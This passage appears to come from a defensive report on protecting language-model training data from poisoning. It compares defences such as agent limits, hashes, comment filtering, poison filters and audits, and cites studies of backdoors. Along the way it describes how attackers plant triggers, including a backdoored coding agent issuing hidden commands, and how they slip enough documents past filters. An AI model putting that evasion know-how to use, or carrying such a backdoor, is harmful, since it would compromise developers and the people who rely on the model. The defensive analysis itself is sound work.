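Here C is the yearly cost of the defence, L is the loss in the worst plausible case, and r is the share of L that the defence prevents. Suppose a backdoor in a coding agent could cause a $1 billion loss, and the developer thinks the chance of this is between 0.5% and 10% a year.

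| Defence | Yearly cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can do | $2 million | 80% | 0.25% |
| Removing comments | $5 million | 10% | 5% |
| Training only on licensed text | $300 million | 90% | 33% |

These figures are also invented. They assume that removing comments prevents little of the loss because many attackers would switch to another route.

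At any likelihood in the range, the limits on the agent are worthwhile and training only on licensed text is not. Only the decision about comments depends on the true likelihood, so better evidence would be most useful there.

The weakness of this method is that its results depend on the chosen worst case. If the developer assumed a loss ten times as large, the break-even chances would fall to 0.025%, 0.5% and 3.3%. Removing comments would then be worthwhile almost anywhere in the range, and even licensed text might be. An assessor can justify almost any defence by imagining a bad enough disaster, so the worst case should be based on something concrete, such as a list of the accounts and files the agent can reach.

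### What the defences cover

The table shows which routes each of the eight defences would close. "Partly" means an attacker could still get some text through, or the defence works only in some cases.

| Defence | Expired domains | Encyclopedia edits | Comments | New websites | Hubs and contractors | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on agents | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Reduces harm |
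| File-integrity checks | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Separate treatment of comments | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Provenance weighting | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Comparison of crawls | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Delayed snapshots | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Poison filters | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Backdoor audits | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

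For a developer that sells a coding agent, limits on what the agent can do are the strongest candidate for first place. They work the same way whether the poison came from a comment or an employee, and whether the attack took 250 documents or 500,000. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, suggests treating a model as an untrusted part of a larger system and designing the system so that bad output does less harm.

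*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a backdoor that ordinary tests did not detect. Another AI model judged that 98.5% of the backdoor commands triggered by the file path would have worked. An agent without permission to run programs from unknown addresses could still write such a command, but the command would fail.

These limits make the product less convenient, and if the agent asks for approval too often, people may start to approve everything without reading it. The limits also don't stop a chatbot from giving false medical advice or wrongly warning shoppers against a kettle, so a developer that sells only a chatbot would have more reason to start with defences for the web text it trains on.

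### Checking files and changes

File-integrity checks cheaply stop the swapping of stored files, but strict checks on a dataset made of links also reject many harmless pictures.

Published hashes help only if the people who download the data check them. Carlini and colleagues found that two of their ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had included hashes from the beginning. For each dataset, only one of the six most popular download programs could check the hashes, and the one for PubFig required the user to run a separate script.

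NSA goes further and recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the change digitally, and that the developer keep a log that people can add to but not alter. Before each training run, the developer should check that the stored data is still authentic and stop the run if it isn't. Signing and logging changes is one of the few defences that could deter insiders, because it records who changed what. It wouldn't stop an employee with permission to add data from adding poisoned data that looks normal.

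### Treating web text according to its source

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to the pipeline, but they haven't tested any of them against an attacker. One is to remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. The existing filters do little to tell planted comments from ordinary ones. They passed 5.5% of planted comments and 7.2% of ordinary ones, and Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant.

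Treating comments separately loses some honest discussion, which may be valuable on a forum but worthless under a news story. It also requires software that recognises every kind of comment section. A developer could start with WordPress, which appears on most pages with comment systems, but 27.5% of the pages had a generic form that a rule written for WordPress might miss.

Provenance weighting gives less weight to text from sources that outsiders can easily control. About 23% of the pages with comment systems seemed to let people post without an account. If a developer kept only one in ten of those pages, an attacker who relied on them would need ten times as many comments, about 63,000 instead of 6,300. The developer could treat new domains, or domains with new owners, the same way.

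It is hard to decide which sources to trust. The NSA calls judging them by domain ad hoc and insufficient, and prefers Carlini and colleagues' idea of trusting only what appears on many websites. But that rule could exclude the work of an honest expert who is the only person to have written about a subject. Both approaches would favour large, established sites over small ones.

A developer could also compare crawls and flag pages with new comments, which could reveal a campaign that added similar comments to thousands of pages in the same month. But about 36% of the addresses in Common Crawl's December 2025 release were new, so they had no earlier version to compare. Carlini and colleagues also point out that there is no realistic limit on how much an honest page might change. An attacker who spread the comments over a year would be harder to notice.

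Delayed snapshots protect only sources with reliable reviewers, such as Wikipedia. A one-day delay would barely inconvenience a developer, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that it would remove most of the bad edits that now get through. In response, an attacker could choose articles that few people watch, or use fake accounts to restore edits that volunteers remove. The delay also has to let trusted editors make corrections without letting attackers remove good text. Wikipedia supplies so few of the documents in a typical web dataset that a developer could reasonably leave the delay to Wikimedia.

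### Why a poison filter has to be nearly perfect

Poison filters try to recognise the planted text itself. The share that a filter catches is its recall, R. If m poisoned documents reach the filter, the number that get through is

m × (1 − R)

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor and 100 were not. To be reasonably safe from that attack, a developer would want no more than 100 to get through, so it needs

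R ≥ 1 − 100/m

| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Recall needed to let through no more than 100 | Let through at 90% recall | Let through at 98.4% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 50 | 8 |
| 2,500 | 96% | 250 | 40 |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 2,500 | 400 |
| 250,000 | 99.96% | 25,000 | 4,000 |

A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents forces the attacker to produce ten times as many. That would be a serious obstacle if the attack needed 8.9 million documents, but an attack that needs 250 would still require only 2,500.

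The 98.4% is the average recall of a filter for captioned pictures, which *TraceGuard* (2026) tested on 19 poisoned datasets. The filter's recall never fell below 90%, while three other filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. If a text filter caught the same share of poisoned documents as *TraceGuard*, an attacker would need to get about 15,600 documents to the filter for 250 to pass. At the HalfLife survival rate, the attacker would have to post about 400,000 comments, which a program could do in under five days at one a second.

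The filter also discarded 5.4% of the clean examples. Olmo 3's web data contained 9.7 billion documents after deduplication, so the same error rate would remove about 520 million clean ones. If the data contained 2,500 poisoned documents, only about one in 210,000 discarded documents would be poisoned. Nobody could check the discarded documents by hand for signs of an attack.

Filters can do much worse on fine-tuning data that looks normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies contributors who submit poisoned examples to extract other people's data from the finished model. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and ran three methods for detecting unusual text. Most versions caught none of the poisoned examples, although one caught 40%. The poisoned examples were ordinary requests and answers on the right subject, so they contained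 little unusual text to detect.

To give the defender more help, Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled samples of their own poison. It sorted examples into five groups, four poisoned and one clean, with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing every example it flagged as poisoned still didn't reliably stop the attack. Training data can therefore pass screening and still change how a model behaves.

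A filter is still worth having against careless attackers. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that theirs stopped more obvious kinds of poison. But a developer shouldn't count on a filter to keep the number of poisoned documents below a few hundred.

### Auditing the finished model

An audit can find poison however it got in, even if an insider planted it, because the audit examines the model instead of the data. But an audit happens late, when removing the poison may mean repeating months of training.

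Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit. They asked the model directly about its preferences, had an automated auditor question it over several turns, and wrote the opening words of an answer for the model to finish. These methods sometimes revealed a planted preference, but worked less well when the preference appeared only after a password. Because an audit can easily miss a backdoor, a clean result is a weak reason to relax other defences.

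Vassilev and colleagues describe newer proposals to look for signs of a backdoor inside the model or watch for triggers while people use it. A developer with access to the weights could try both. For now, audits are most useful for checking data from contractors and hubs, because if an audit finds a problem there, the developer has to repeat only the later, cheaper stages of training.

### What official guidance asks for

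Much of NSA's advice on web data depends on the kind of dataset. It recommends hashes for lists of links, and delayed or randomised snapshots for sites such as Wikipedia. It advises organisations that lack the resources to check general web crawls properly not to use those crawls until there are better ways to establish trust. A small company could follow this advice by buying a model, but frontier developers have built their models on such crawls.

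The NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison, provided there are few poisoned examples. This helps against attacks that make the whole model worse, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* showed five months later that it does little against backdoors. A developer that relied on this guidance for both kinds of attack could spend money on data that gives little protection against backdoors, which are more dangerous.

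The guidance tells organisations to keep assessing their risks with NIST's general frameworks and to set priorities, but it gives no scale or score for the likelihood of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, much as the transport researchers do, but not by likelihood. They also decline to recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how people will use the system.

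The NSA considers it impractical, for now, to prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data. It asks developers to describe their methods and, ideally, provide evidence such as test results. A customer can't tell from the broad list in OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra how much planted text the cleaning removes.

A developer could answer that question by publishing the share of harmless test comments that survive its pipeline. Attackers could use this figure to estimate roughly how many comments they need, but not to choose which pages to target. It would also let outsiders check whether the filters improve from one model to the next.
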